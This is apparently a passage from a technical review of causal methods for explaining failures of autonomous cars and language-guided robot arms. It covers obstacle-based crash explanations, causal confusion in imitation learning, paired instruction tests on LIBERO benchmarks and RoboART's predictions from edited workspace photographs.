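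Elimelech and colleagues tested their version on 32 crashes, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. They found the crashes with a method from *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024). It repeatedly makes local changes to a scene and re-simulates only the affected part of the run, until the car fails. Because the method searches for failures, these crashes may not resemble those the car would have in ordinary driving.

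The medians for the eight crashes with 15 obstacles were:

| Search | Total runs | Obstacles in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 1,152 | 3 |
| Guided, 100 preparatory runs | 1,261 | 3 |
| Guided, 200 preparatory runs | 399 | 3 |
| Guided, 300 preparatory runs | 435 | 3 |
| Guided, 100 preparatory runs, without step 4 | 109 | 9.5 |

Too little preparation makes step 4 much longer, because every extra obstacle on the track doubles the number of subsets to test. With 300 preparatory runs, step 3 typically ended with seven obstacles on the track. Putting them back took seven runs and testing their 128 subsets took another 128, for a total of 435 including the preparation. With 100 preparatory runs, the ranking was so poor that step 3 ended with 9 or 10 obstacles, and step 4 took about as long as the exhaustive search. Skipping step 4 saves nearly all the effort, but the explanation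 is then three times as large as it needs to be.

The saving from 1,152 runs to 399 is measured against an inefficient exhaustive search, which tested every combination of the obstacles that the car had observed, even after it had found the answer. A better search would try single obstacles first, then pairs, then groups of three, and stop at the first success. If a car has observed 11 obstacles and three of them explain the crash, this takes at most 1 + 11 + 55 + 165 = 232 runs, which is fewer than 399. The June experiment therefore does not establish that ranking the obstacles is worth the effort.

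The October experiment is more convincing because its exhaustive search did proceed in order of size and stop early. Yaacov and colleagues used 15 track configurations, 12 in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, a more detailed driving simulator. For each configuration, they collected 100 crashes with 15 to 19 obstacles, all observed by the car. They never removed the obstacle that the car hit, so the search could not return that obstacle as a trivial answer.

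With 50 preparatory runs, the guided search needed fewer runs than the exhaustive one for every track and number of obstacles, but the size of the reduction varied widely. On one long, wide LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, the number of runs fell from 301 to 76. On MetaDrive's curved road with 19 obstacles, it fell only from 340 to 324.

The guided search always finds a necessary explanation if removing all the obstacles prevents the crash. This is a safe assumption when the track itself is easy to drive, but less so when one obstacle has to stay, because the car might hit that obstacle even on an otherwise empty track.

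### Finding a similar scene without the crash

A necessary explanation identifies which obstacles to move but not how far to move them. Yaacov and colleagues also used their explanations to find a specific crash-free scene as close as possible to the original. They used a third of a fixed number of runs to find necessary explanations. For each remaining run, they picked one of these explanations at random and moved only its obstacles.

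They compared this with random search and with DeCaF, which Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) presented in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*. DeCaF is designed for engineers who test machines in Simulink, a widely used modelling program. In one example, the machine is an automatic gearbox, and its inputs are the throttle and brake over 50 seconds. DeCaF represents the throttle with seven numbers and the brake with three. It runs many simulations and trains a statistical model on them to predict which inputs will pass the test. It then uses the model to propose an input that is close to the failed one but should pass, and checks the proposal in the simulator.

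The statistical model learns correlations between inputs and test results, although Ghazal and colleagues call it causal. The causal evidence comes from the simulations that follow, which they use to check that a proposal works. They also undo its changes to one input at a time to see whether the failure returns, and randomise everything the proposal did not change to see whether the changes are enough by themselves. On 402 failing tests of three systems, the best version of DeCaF had an average success rate of 82%.

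The gearbox example shows why the first of these checks matters. The engine exceeded its limit of 4,750 revolutions per minute within ten seconds, and DeCaF proposed two changes to the throttle and one to the brake. Only one of the throttle changes applies in the first ten seconds. The other two changes begin after 16 seconds, too late to prevent the failure, so a search for a minimal set of changes would have dropped them.

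In LiteRacer, with a limit of 400 runs, Yaacov and colleagues' method and random search both avoided the original crash every time, while DeCaF sometimes failed. The new method, which uses necessary explanations, generally found altered scenes closer to the original. On one short, narrow track with 19 obstacles, the average distance between the original scene and the altered one was 0.42 with necessary explanations, 0.67 with DeCaF and 1.03 with random search. The order was similar elsewhere, and DeCaF found closer scenes than the new method in only one of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles.

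In MetaDrive, the new method also succeeded more often. With a budget of 100 runs on the straight road with 18 obstacles, it avoided the crash in 15 of 20 cases, compared with nine for random search and three for DeCaF. With 400 runs, it had the highest success rate throughout. Its lead over random search was not always large, and with 300 runs on the curved road with 18 obstacles, random search had 18 successes and the new method had 17.

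The comparison puts DeCaF at a disadvantage because its designers built it for signals that vary over time, not for the positions of stationary obstacles, though Yaacov and colleagues did use the version with the best published success rate. DeCaF was also slower, taking 18 minutes on one track where the other two methods took 11.

Some of the gain in closeness may also come simply from moving few obstacles, rather than from moving the right ones. Distances of this kind grow with the square root of the number of obstacles moved, so a search that moves 12 obstacles makes a total change about twice as large, on average, as one that moves three by similar amounts. A random search restricted to small groups of obstacles would show how much of the gain this explains. The higher success rates in MetaDrive are better evidence that the explanations identify the right obstacles, although the same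 comparison would be useful there.

### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Removing an object is only one way to change a scene, and often a drastic one. The on/off model cannot distinguish a crash that disappears when an obstacle is 20 centimetres further left from one that disappears only when the obstacle is gone, although these are different sorts of failure.

An earlier approach, sensitivity analysis, makes small changes to a failing run, such as moving obstacles, and maps where the failure persists. According to Elimelech and colleagues, this can show which parts of a scene are most strongly associated with the failure, but it does not explain what caused it.

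Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, combine the two ideas. In their October 2026 extension, each obstacle's variables are its coordinates, with an extra value for "absent". A cause is now a set of obstacles together with the new positions that would prevent the crash, and smaller changes take priority. The responsibility of an obstacle becomes

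1 / (1 + d)

where d is the total distance between the original scene and the nearest crash-preventing scene that involves moving it. If d simply counts the obstacles that change other than the one in question, this is the older measure. Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions*, had also based an account of causes on distance, so the idea is not entirely new.

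In one crash, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 were the only sufficient explanation. Removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevented the crash, so all five had a responsibility of 1 in the on/off model, and the search had no reason to try one before another. After 200 runs with shifted obstacles, the estimates were:

| Obstacle | Responsibility with distance | Distance d that this implies |
|---|---|---|
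| 8 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 1.78 |

The three obstacles in the explanation now come first. Shifting obstacle 8 slightly was enough to prevent the crash, but the changes involving obstacles 0 and 5 had to be much larger.

The same crash confirms that obstacles can protect a car. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 cause the crash when they are alone on the track, but the car does not crash when only obstacle 0 is missing. Some of the other obstacles must have put the car on a different path. An engineer who had only the sufficient explanation would have had no reason to suspect obstacle 0.

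Yaacov and colleagues tested the new ranking on 15 tracks in the same two simulators, with 10 to 14 obstacles. Searches for a sufficient explanation consistently needed fewer runs with the new ranking than with the on/off one. They also computed every sufficient explanation for each crash and scored, from 0 to 1, how early each ranking placed the obstacles in those explanations. On one LiteRacer track with 12 obstacles, the new ranking raised the score from 0.10 to 0.45. The score rose in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles and stayed the same in the other.

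This experiment is strong evidence for the new procedure as a whole. But unlike the old procedure, the new one moves obstacles instead of removing them, and it also gives small changes more weight. The experiment does not test these differences separately, so the weighting may have contributed less to the result than its place in the theory suggests.

The user also has to choose a distance measure, which affects the ranking just as the choice of units affected the rover's nearest braking state. Yaacov and colleagues tried two. The usual Euclidean distance tracks each obstacle individually. The Chamfer distance compares each obstacle with the nearest one in the other scene, so swapping two identical obstacles counts as no change. The new ranking kept most of its advantage with the Chamfer distance.

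### Randomness, traffic and the choice of simulator

All three 2026 papers on these explanations assume that the environment is the only source of variation. Under this assumption, two runs of the same scene end the same way, so a single rerun is enough to test the effect of removing an object. The assumption fails for a physical car, or for a policy that samples its actions without a fixed seed.

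Suppose a car hits obstacle 6 in 60% of runs, and in 40% of runs after obstacle 3 is removed. Lewis extended his theory to cases like this by counting an event as a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) also observes that definitions of cause need adapting before they can apply to probabilistic systems. But someone has to decide how large a drop in probability is enough, and the smallest set of obstacles whose removal "prevents" the crash will depend on that decision.

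Running each scene repeatedly also takes more computation. With 25 runs of a scene, the standard error of the estimated crash rate can be as high as 10 percentage points, so a drop from 60% to 40% would be hard to distinguish from chance. Even with only 25 runs per scene, a search that tests 399 scenes would take nearly 10,000 runs.

The obstacles in these experiments stand still, and removing one has no effect on the others. In traffic, however, if a tester removed a slow lorry from a motorway, the cars behind it would speed up and the robot car would meet them in different places. A simulator can reproduce these changes, but the causal model cannot represent them because it has no links between obstacles. If removing the lorry prevented the crash, the tester would not know whether the lorry itself or the traffic it was holding up had caused it.

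The results also depend on the simulator. In MetaDrive, the guided search saved much less effort than in LiteRacer, and crash-free scenes were harder to find. Each simulator had its own roads and neural network, so it is unclear whether the simulator, the roads or the network made the difference. None of the experiments used a physical car. LiteRacer moves its car according to a "bicycle model", which simplifies the steering to one front wheel and one rear wheel. When shifting an obstacle by 0.11 decides whether the car crashes, a similar-sized error in the simulated steering or lidar could change which obstacles appear in the explanation.

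## Paired tests of policies that follow language instructions

A robot arm that picks up the soup when asked for soup may be following the instruction, or it may have learned to pick up the soup whenever it is at that particular table. Both would produce the same movement, so the arm's success does not show which explanation is correct. In a paired test, the tester runs the policy twice from the same starting state and changes only the instruction, perhaps asking for the butter beside the soup the second time. If the arm picks up the soup again, the instruction did not determine what it picked up.

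The tester can also keep the instruction and move only the soup, and the arm should then go to the new position. The arm must be physically able to do the altered task, since otherwise its failure is no evidence about how it responds to the instruction. Both runs need the same random seed.

Because the tester chooses the change in advance, each pair takes only one extra run, whereas a search for the obstacles that caused a crash can take hundreds. But like LIBERO-MAX, the test does not find the smallest change that matters.

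### Causal confusion

Most of these policies learn by imitation. A network is trained on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action from the observation at each moment. This training does not distinguish what caused the expert's action from what merely accompanied it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the resulting fault with a light on a car's dashboard.

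In one illustration, a driving network receives a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the car brakes. A second network receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the expert's braking accurately on recordings, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

The light is an effect of braking, but it also predicts braking very well. Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains five 20-frame stretches of braking, and the light shows whether the car was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after the stretch ends, so it agrees with the expert in 990 of the 1,000 frames. But a car that drives by this rule never brakes, because the light stays off until the car has braked.

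A paired test would expose the fault. If someone switched the light on or off without changing the road, the network's braking would change but the expert's would not.

De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that showed the same symptom. Other researchers had trained two networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The network that also received the car's recent path predicted unseen recordings better, but when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance of the other network and had almost twice as many collisions on average.

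De Haan and colleagues used interventions to find the right causes. They trained one network that can run on any subset of its inputs. Each subset is a hypothesis about what the expert responded to, so n inputs give 2ⁿ hypotheses. They then ran the network with a different subset in each episode, fitted a linear model that predicts the score from which inputs were visible, and kept the inputs that raised the score. In another version, an expert labels the states on which the hypotheses disagree most.

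De Haan and colleagues tested both versions on two simple control tasks, adding the previous action to the observation as a decoy. Both versions identified the true causes, and running the candidate policies took only tens of episodes. On three Atari games, running the candidates also improved the scores, but asking an expert did not help. The method needs each input to represent one thing, and scores fell when de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs together on one of the control tasks.

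Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, removed the need for an expert by intervening on the robot's starting state, which most testers can set anyway. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes causal confusion as a persistent hazard, because each instance has so far needed its own fix or repeated access to an expert. It also mentions a rival explanation, covariate shift, in which the robot's own actions lead it into situations that the recordings do not cover. The two explanations overlap, since the dashboard light does no harm until the network's own braking controls it.

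For a policy that takes instructions, the scene can be a misleading cue, like the dashboard light. If every recording at a certain table shows someone picking up the soup, the table alone predicts the action, and the instruction adds no information.

### A new instruction in a familiar scene

Developers commonly report their policies' scores on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are identical to its training tasks except for barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions. A policy can therefore score above 90% by repeating memorised movements.

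Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, keep LIBERO's scenes but give new instructions that are feasible in them. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks in four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) tests spatial language, with targets that were part of the background in the original task.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the one in the original task.
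- CF-Long (10 tasks) has instructions with several steps and new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) asks for objects that the policy never met during fine-tuning, such as a banana.

They ran each task 50 times. The grounding rate is the share of runs in which the gripper touches the requested object, and the success rate is the share in which the robot completes the task. They also counted how often the arm did the scene's old task instead. The success rates, in percent, were:

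| Policy | Standard tasks | Standard tasks, no instruction | New instruction, does the new task | New instruction, does the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

With a new instruction, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs and the old task's object in 65.6%. On CF-Object, the suite where it did worst, it completed the new task in 5.8% of runs.

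How often a policy succeeds without an instruction depends on how easily the task can be inferred from the scene. Without instructions, π0.5 completed between 57% and 72% of runs on three of LIBERO's four suites, but only 10.2% on the fourth, LIBERO-Goal. All ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share a single scene, so a policy that always completed the same task would score 10%.

π0 lost four fifths of its success when it had no instruction, so it clearly depends on the words. Even so, it did the newly requested task less than 10% of the time. Deleting the instruction is therefore a poor substitute for changing it.

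Inability to handle the new object cannot fully explain the low success rate, because the arm usually performed the old task competently. Fang and colleagues also removed the old task's object from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the new instructions. Average success over the three policies rose from 20% to 40%, and grounding rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. So in many of the failed runs, the arm had the necessary skill but went to the familiar object, though 60% of runs still failed without that object. Removing the object also made the table less crowded, and a control with an unfamiliar object in the same spot would show how much that contributed.

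The same mistake occurs with physical arms. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a Franka arm with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle of three identical cups and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. When they asked for the left cup, the arm took the middle one in eight of ten trials. In another scene, where the arm had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana, it often added the banana when they asked only for the apple.

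### Moving and replacing objects

In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues vary the scene as well as the instruction. They alter an object's colour, texture or size, move objects around, change the background or lighting, reword the instruction, or ask for a different target or action.

When asked for the salad dressing, a policy grasped a tin of alphabet soup that stood in its place. When the researchers removed the dressing and left its place empty, the gripper closed on air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

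Policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to zero or near zero when objects were moved or the task changed. In one suite with moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of runs, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. Rewording the instruction or changing an object's appearance did much less harm, but Zhou and colleagues warn that this stability comes largely from memorisation. An arm that repeats a fixed movement will do so whether the instruction is reworded or replaced with nonsense.

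Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, reran the tests with moved objects on three suites and six policies. π0.5 succeeded in 31.7% of runs, and the other five policies succeeded in 0% to 11.2%. The benchmark itself may cause some of these failures. No policy or repair method they tried ever succeeded on six of the 20 tasks in two of the suites, although π0.5 went to the right object in at least 60% of runs on five of those six. Something other than a memorised position must be making those tasks hard.

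The LIBERO-Plus benchmark also varies the language, the appearance of the scene and the physical set-up. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, cite it as evidence that policies perform much worse after changes as simple as a new camera viewpoint or a different starting position for the robot. Its changes to object layout are much gentler than LIBERO-PRO's. Under these gentler changes, the six policies tested by Zhang and colleagues went to the right object in 88% to 95% of runs and completed the task in 60% to 86%. A score for "moved objects" therefore depends heavily on how the benchmark moves them. LIBERO-PRO swaps the requested object with another, so a policy that has memorised the requested object's position finds something to grasp there.

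### Two shortcuts that look alike

Zhang and colleagues then examined why the arm returns to the old position. They recorded where the gripper first closed, because success also depends on grasping and placing. After the exchange, five of the six policies closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 runs and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, went to the old position in 121 of 200 runs and reached the moved object in 42.

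The policy may have linked the memorized position to the scene, so that it reaches there whenever it is at this table, or to the word "soup", so that it reaches there at any table when the instruction contains that word. The exchange cannot separate these explanations, because the scene and the instruction are still paired as they were in training and both correspond to the same position.

Asking for a different object in an unchanged scene can show which cue a robot arm relies on. Suppose that in training, the soup was always on the left when it was the target, and the butter was always on the right when it was the target. The tester sets up the scene used for the soup, where the butter is at the back, and asks for the butter. An arm that relies on the scene goes left, one that has linked the word "butter" to a position goes right, and one that uses its camera to find the butter goes to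 the back.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on five scenes:

| Policy | Runs | Closed where the scene's usual target stands | Closed at the requested object's usual position | Closed on the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

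OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly take what Zhang and colleagues call the scene shortcut. The three π models mostly take the instruction shortcut, in which the model uses the words to select a remembered position instead of the object in view. This may be why, in LIBERO-CF, π0 depended heavily on having an instruction but rarely carried out a new one.

When the π models get a new instruction, the arm's behaviour changes, but the arm still goes to the wrong place. The models would pass a test that measured only whether the behaviour changed, so a paired test has to specify the correct response as well as the change.

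Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, also left the scene unchanged and asked for a different visible object. They tested two VLAs and two world-action models, policies that also learn to predict what the camera will record. In simulation, the arm went for the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of runs and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots in six scenes, the VLA π0.5 completed the original task in 74.2% of runs and the requested one in 5.8%. The other VLA, GR00T N1.7, completed the original task in 90.8% of runs and the requested one in 3.3%.

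Their simulated result for π0.5 seems to contradict the table above, where the model seldom went to the scene's usual target. One reason may be that this LIBERO suite has only two training positions for its targets. The position that a policy has linked to the butter is therefore often where the soup now stands, and an arm that goes there appears to be fetching the soup. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes in which the two positions differ. This overlap can affect only some requests, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The two groups may also have tested differently trained versions of the model.

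Jiang and colleagues also looked for the request inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They trained a linear classifier on the network's internal representation of the instruction, and it identified the requested object with almost perfect accuracy. The network therefore does not lose the request altogether. The result shows little else, because the classifier reads the part of the network that holds the words. They acknowledge that their analysis does not establish what causes the failure. Establishing the cause requires changing something inside the network and observing what the arm does.

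### Cutting one route at a time

π0.5 handles its input as tokens, which are small pieces such as a word or a patch of the image, and each token can draw information from others. Attention measures how heavily it draws on each. When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle in the scene, the share of attention from the words "wine bottle" to the bottle's patches rose from 0% to 30%. Over nine objects, the requested object's patches received 6.4 times as much of this attention as the average patch. For the four other policies in which they measured it, the figure was between 0.8 and 1.5.

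π0.5 thus appeared to locate the moved object, but its arm usually went to the old position. Either the network did not use the object's location to choose an action, or it did use the location and something else outweighed it.

The instruction can influence the action by two routes. On the grounding route, image tokens draw on the object's name, and the tokens that generate the action then draw on the image. On the direct route, the action tokens draw on the words themselves. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn by masking the connections, and left the images and the instruction exactly as they were. These are the results for 200 runs with moved objects:

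| Route blocked | Closed on the moved object | Closed at its old position | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Blocking the grounding route eliminated π0.5's reaches to the moved object, which means the policy had been using the object's location. Blocking the direct route more than doubled those reaches, so that route had been biasing the arm toward the old position.

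The count of reaches can be lower than the count of completed tasks because Zhang and colleagues did not count reaches in two of the five tasks. In those two, the moved object stood at another object's usual position, where an arm might close simply because it usually does. They kept these runs in the total of 200, although only the other 120 could have counted as reaches. Among those 120, the share with a reach rose from 24% to 53%.

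Blocking the direct route hardly mattered in familiar scenes, where the object is in its usual position and both routes lead to the same spot. The arm still went to the object in 199 of 200 runs. This result also serves as a control, since it shows that masking the connections does not simply damage the network. In a repeat of the experiment, the arm still reached the object 213 times out of 250 with the grounding route blocked, so either route is usually enough in familiar scenes.

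Changing the images or the instruction could not have produced this finding. Both routes begin with the same words, so replacing or deleting the instruction alters both at once, and the arm's movement shows only their combined effect. Suppose the grounding route pulls towards the moved object with strength 2 and the direct route pulls towards the old position with strength 3. The arm goes to the old position, as it would if the strengths were 0 and 3. In a structural causal model, editing the input sets the value of the instruction, while masking a route removes one of the arrows leading from it.

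π0 is an actual case of the same behaviour with a different cause. Like π0.5, it usually returned to the old position. But with the direct route blocked it still did so in 198 of 200 runs, and it never reached the moved object. There was apparently no usable location for the direct route to override.

Zhang and colleagues also fed different instructions into the two routes. In a task with orange juice, they kept the original instruction on the grounding route and put the instruction for another object on the direct route. The gripper closed at that object's usual position in 16 of 50 runs, compared with none when the direct route carried the original instruction or nothing. This is good evidence that the direct route carries remembered positions.

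The two routes do not completely separate grounding from habit, because the word tokens that the action tokens attend to already contain information from the image, and the image tokens may also encode remembered positions. With both routes blocked, no information from the instruction reaches the action, but the arm still went to the old position in 86 of 200 runs. π0.5 therefore seems to have some of the scene shortcut as well.

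Researchers can also set a value inside the network instead of blocking a route. Ahmed and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each internal state as a combination of a few features from a large set. They named a feature only if a statement such as "the arm goes down next" was true almost every time the feature was active. They then held one feature at a high value while the policy ran. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 kinds of motion. Random features of equal strength did not steer the arm.

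Ahmed and colleagues use the same features in an alarm that describes failures as they happen. The alarm might report, for example, that the policy was about to close the gripper although the feature for "gripper near the bowl" was inactive. This part of the work is correlational. Steering the arm with a feature proves that the feature can affect the arm's movement, but a particular failure may still have had another cause.

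A policy's written reasoning can also influence its actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found this effect for one policy on ten simulated tasks. However, the driving model Alpamayo-1.5 planned paths that matched its reasoning no more often than chance.

### Repairs and what still fails

Fang and colleagues designed a repair called counterfactual action guidance. It asks what the policy would have done without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference that the instruction makes:

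action = a₀ + ω (a₁ − a₀)

Here a₁ is the movement that the policy plans with the instruction, a₀ is the movement without it, and ω is 1.5 for the π models. Suppose the arm would move 4 centimetres to the left without the instruction and 1 centimetre to the left with it. The instruction shifts the movement 3 centimetres to the right. Guidance increases this shift to 4.5 centimetres, so the arm moves half a centimetre to the right. If ω is too large, the arm's movements become inaccurate.

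On LIBERO-CF, this raised π0.5's success rate with new instructions from 13.2% to 16.8%. A second version, which takes a₀ from a separate network trained without instructions, raised it to 21.7%. With the second version, the share of runs in which the robot did the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%, but 78% of runs still failed to complete the new one.

On the real arm, the second version raised average success by 17.2 percentage points. It barely helped with the identical cups, where the arm still took the middle cup in seven of the ten trials in which it was told to take the left one. Fang and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations for four of the alternative tasks, with ten trials of each task. With no demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials without guidance and 8 with it. With two demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 22 without guidance and 30 with it. The samples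 are small, but two demonstrations seem to have helped more than the guidance did.

Zhang and colleagues argue that counterfactual action guidance is flawed because exaggerating the effect of the whole instruction also exaggerates the effect of the remembered position. Their fix, pathway-separated guidance, adjusts the two routes separately. π0.5 generates a movement by starting from noise and refining it in steps. At each step, the program computes each route's effect by comparing the network's output with and without that route. It then adds five times the grounding route's effect and subtracts the direct route's effect. This needs no further training, and nobody has to supply the object's position.

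They tested both repairs on π0.5, with these success rates in percent:

| Version | Standard tasks | Moved objects, one LIBERO-PRO suite | New instructions, three LIBERO-CF suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.7 | 16.6 | 12.3 |
| Counterfactual action guidance | 87.7 | 16.4 | 17.9 |
| Pathway-separated guidance | 95.2 | 40.8 | 18.2 |

The middle column supports their diagnosis. Counterfactual action guidance made no overall difference when objects were moved, but it cut the number of runs that reached the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. In most of the runs, the gripper closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been. With new instructions, the two repairs did about equally well, and more than 80% of runs still failed with either one.

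The gain from 16.6% to 40.8% probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of their guidance on tasks and starting states that overlap with those in the test. On runs with no overlap in either, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%. RSS, a rival method that requires training, reached 54.8% on the same suite of moved objects.

Pathway-separated guidance can only amplify a location that the network has already found. It did not help with the barbecue sauce, because that name did not direct attention to the right object. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to π0, the arm reached the moved object in 6 of 500 runs and never completed the task. Distance also matters. In another suite, with targets more than 30 centimetres from their usual positions, guidance raised the share of runs in which π0.5 reached the target from 24% to 50%, but only 13% of runs succeeded.

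### What simulated tabletop tasks leave out

In most LIBERO recordings, the requested object is in nearly the same place each time, so a policy can succeed by going there and gains nothing in training by using its camera to find the object. The benchmarks therefore measure what a policy does after narrow fine-tuning on such recordings, not how strong the same shortcuts are in a policy whose training data showed each object in many positions. The effect of two extra demonstrations on the real arm and the earlier experiment by Xing and colleagues, in which a third object in the training data removed a shortcut, suggest that the shortcuts' strength could be quite different in such a policy.

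The physical trials confirm that the problem exists outside simulators, but they are few and their results vary. In trials with rarely demonstrated targets on Fang and colleagues' arm, π0.5 went for the correct drink can in 19 of 20 trials but the correct cup in only 5 of 20. Zhang and colleagues used one simulated arm, in scenes from LIBERO or modified versions of it. Nobody has yet shown that blocking the direct route has the same effect in a physical robot.

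The tests also deliberately create a conflict between habit and instruction, which is the right way to find out which one controls the arm. But the resulting failure rates do not estimate how often a robot would fail in a kitchen or a warehouse, because that depends on how often people there make unusual requests and how far objects are from their positions in training.

Finally, a run succeeds on these benchmarks only if the scene ends in a specified state. When the requested object is missing or two objects fit the description, a person would want the robot to stop and ask. A policy that did so would score zero, the same as one that tried to grasp an object and missed.

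## Edited scenes whose predictions were checked on real robots

Image editors can produce a counterfactual scene in seconds, but predictions based on it have to be tested on a physical robot. If testers predict from an edited photograph that an arm would fail on a blue table, they can put a blue cloth on the table and count the failures. In two studies, researchers at Google DeepMind edited photographs of their robots' workspaces, predicted how the edits would affect the success rate, and then set up the edited scenes in the laboratory.

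These checks compare success rates because nobody can repeat an attempt on a real arm with exactly the same friction and sensor noise. A laboratory can therefore test how changing a scene affects the success rate, which Pearl calls "doing", but not how one particular attempt would have gone in a different scene, which he calls "imagining".

### How RoboART turns an edited photograph into a success rate

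RoboART, which *Predictive Red Teaming* introduced in February 2025, starts from photographs taken at the beginning of ordinary episodes and from the policy's ordinary success rate. It does not run the robot in the changed conditions. For each change that interests the tester, it takes five steps:

1. An image editor, Imagen 3, receives a photograph and a written request, such as to add a black trash can at the edge of the mat without hiding any objects. It returns four versions.
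2. A vision-language model compares the four versions with the original and picks the best. If none of them shows the requested change accurately, the program discards the photograph.
3. The policy processes the chosen image, and the program records the policy's internal representation of it, a long list of numbers that the policy uses to generate the arm's movement.
4. The program measures how far this list is from the lists for ordinary training photographs. The distance between two lists is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, and the program averages it over the few nearest photographs.
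5. If the average exceeds a threshold, the image counts as an anomaly. The predicted success rate is one minus the share of anomalies.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often new data from the same source will exceed a threshold, whatever their distribution. The program takes n ordinary photographs that the policy did not see in training, and the ordinary success rate R. It sorts the n distances in ascending order and sets the threshold to the distance at position (n + 1)R, with the position rounded up to a whole number.

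Suppose an arm succeeds 60% of the time and nine ordinary photographs have distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.14. Since 10 × 0.6 = 6, the threshold is the sixth-smallest distance, 0.07. The distance of a tenth ordinary photograph is equally likely to fall in any of the ten gaps below, between and above these nine distances, and four of those gaps lie above 0.07. The program will therefore flag 40% of new ordinary photographs, which matches the arm's failure rate.

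The tester edits ten photographs to show blue light, and eight of them have distances above 0.07, so the predicted success rate is 20%. If the editor instead adds a person and only four of the ten exceed 0.07, the prediction stays at 60%, so the person should make no difference.

This procedure matches only the totals, so the 40% of ordinary photographs that the program flags may not be the ones on which the arm fails. An unfamiliar scene is not always difficult, and a policy can also fail on a familiar-looking one, as when LIBERO-PRO swapped familiar objects. RoboART assumes that failures increase with unfamiliarity. No theorem guarantees this, so the evidence for the method comes from the trials.

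### Twelve changes to a real workspace

The researchers trained two policies to grasp objects with a Kuka robot arm, using more than 3,000 demonstrations, all on a pink mat under fixed lighting. One policy is a hybrid that combines planned movements towards an object with finer movements from a diffusion model, and the other uses diffusion throughout. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 ordinary trials.

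The twelve changes were red, green and blue lighting, red, green and blue table backgrounds, a black trash can, a white trash can, a laptop, a candle, a person close to the table, and a different table height. For each change, the researchers edited 100 photographs and ran each policy at least 20 times in the real version of the scene, for a total of more than 500 trials.

Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of the twelve conditions was 0.8 for the hybrid policy and 0.7 for the diffusion policy, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. The predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 10 percentage points for the hybrid policy and 19 for the diffusion policy.

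The measured rates are uncertain too. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured in 20 trials will differ from it by about nine points on average. Even a perfect predictor could therefore have shown an error not far below the hybrid policy's 10 points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the diffusion policy's 19-point error.

Changing the table's height cut the hybrid policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the height would matter much more than the person. This was not obvious in advance, because the demonstrations had objects in many positions on the mat, and the policy might have tolerated a table a few centimetres higher or lower.

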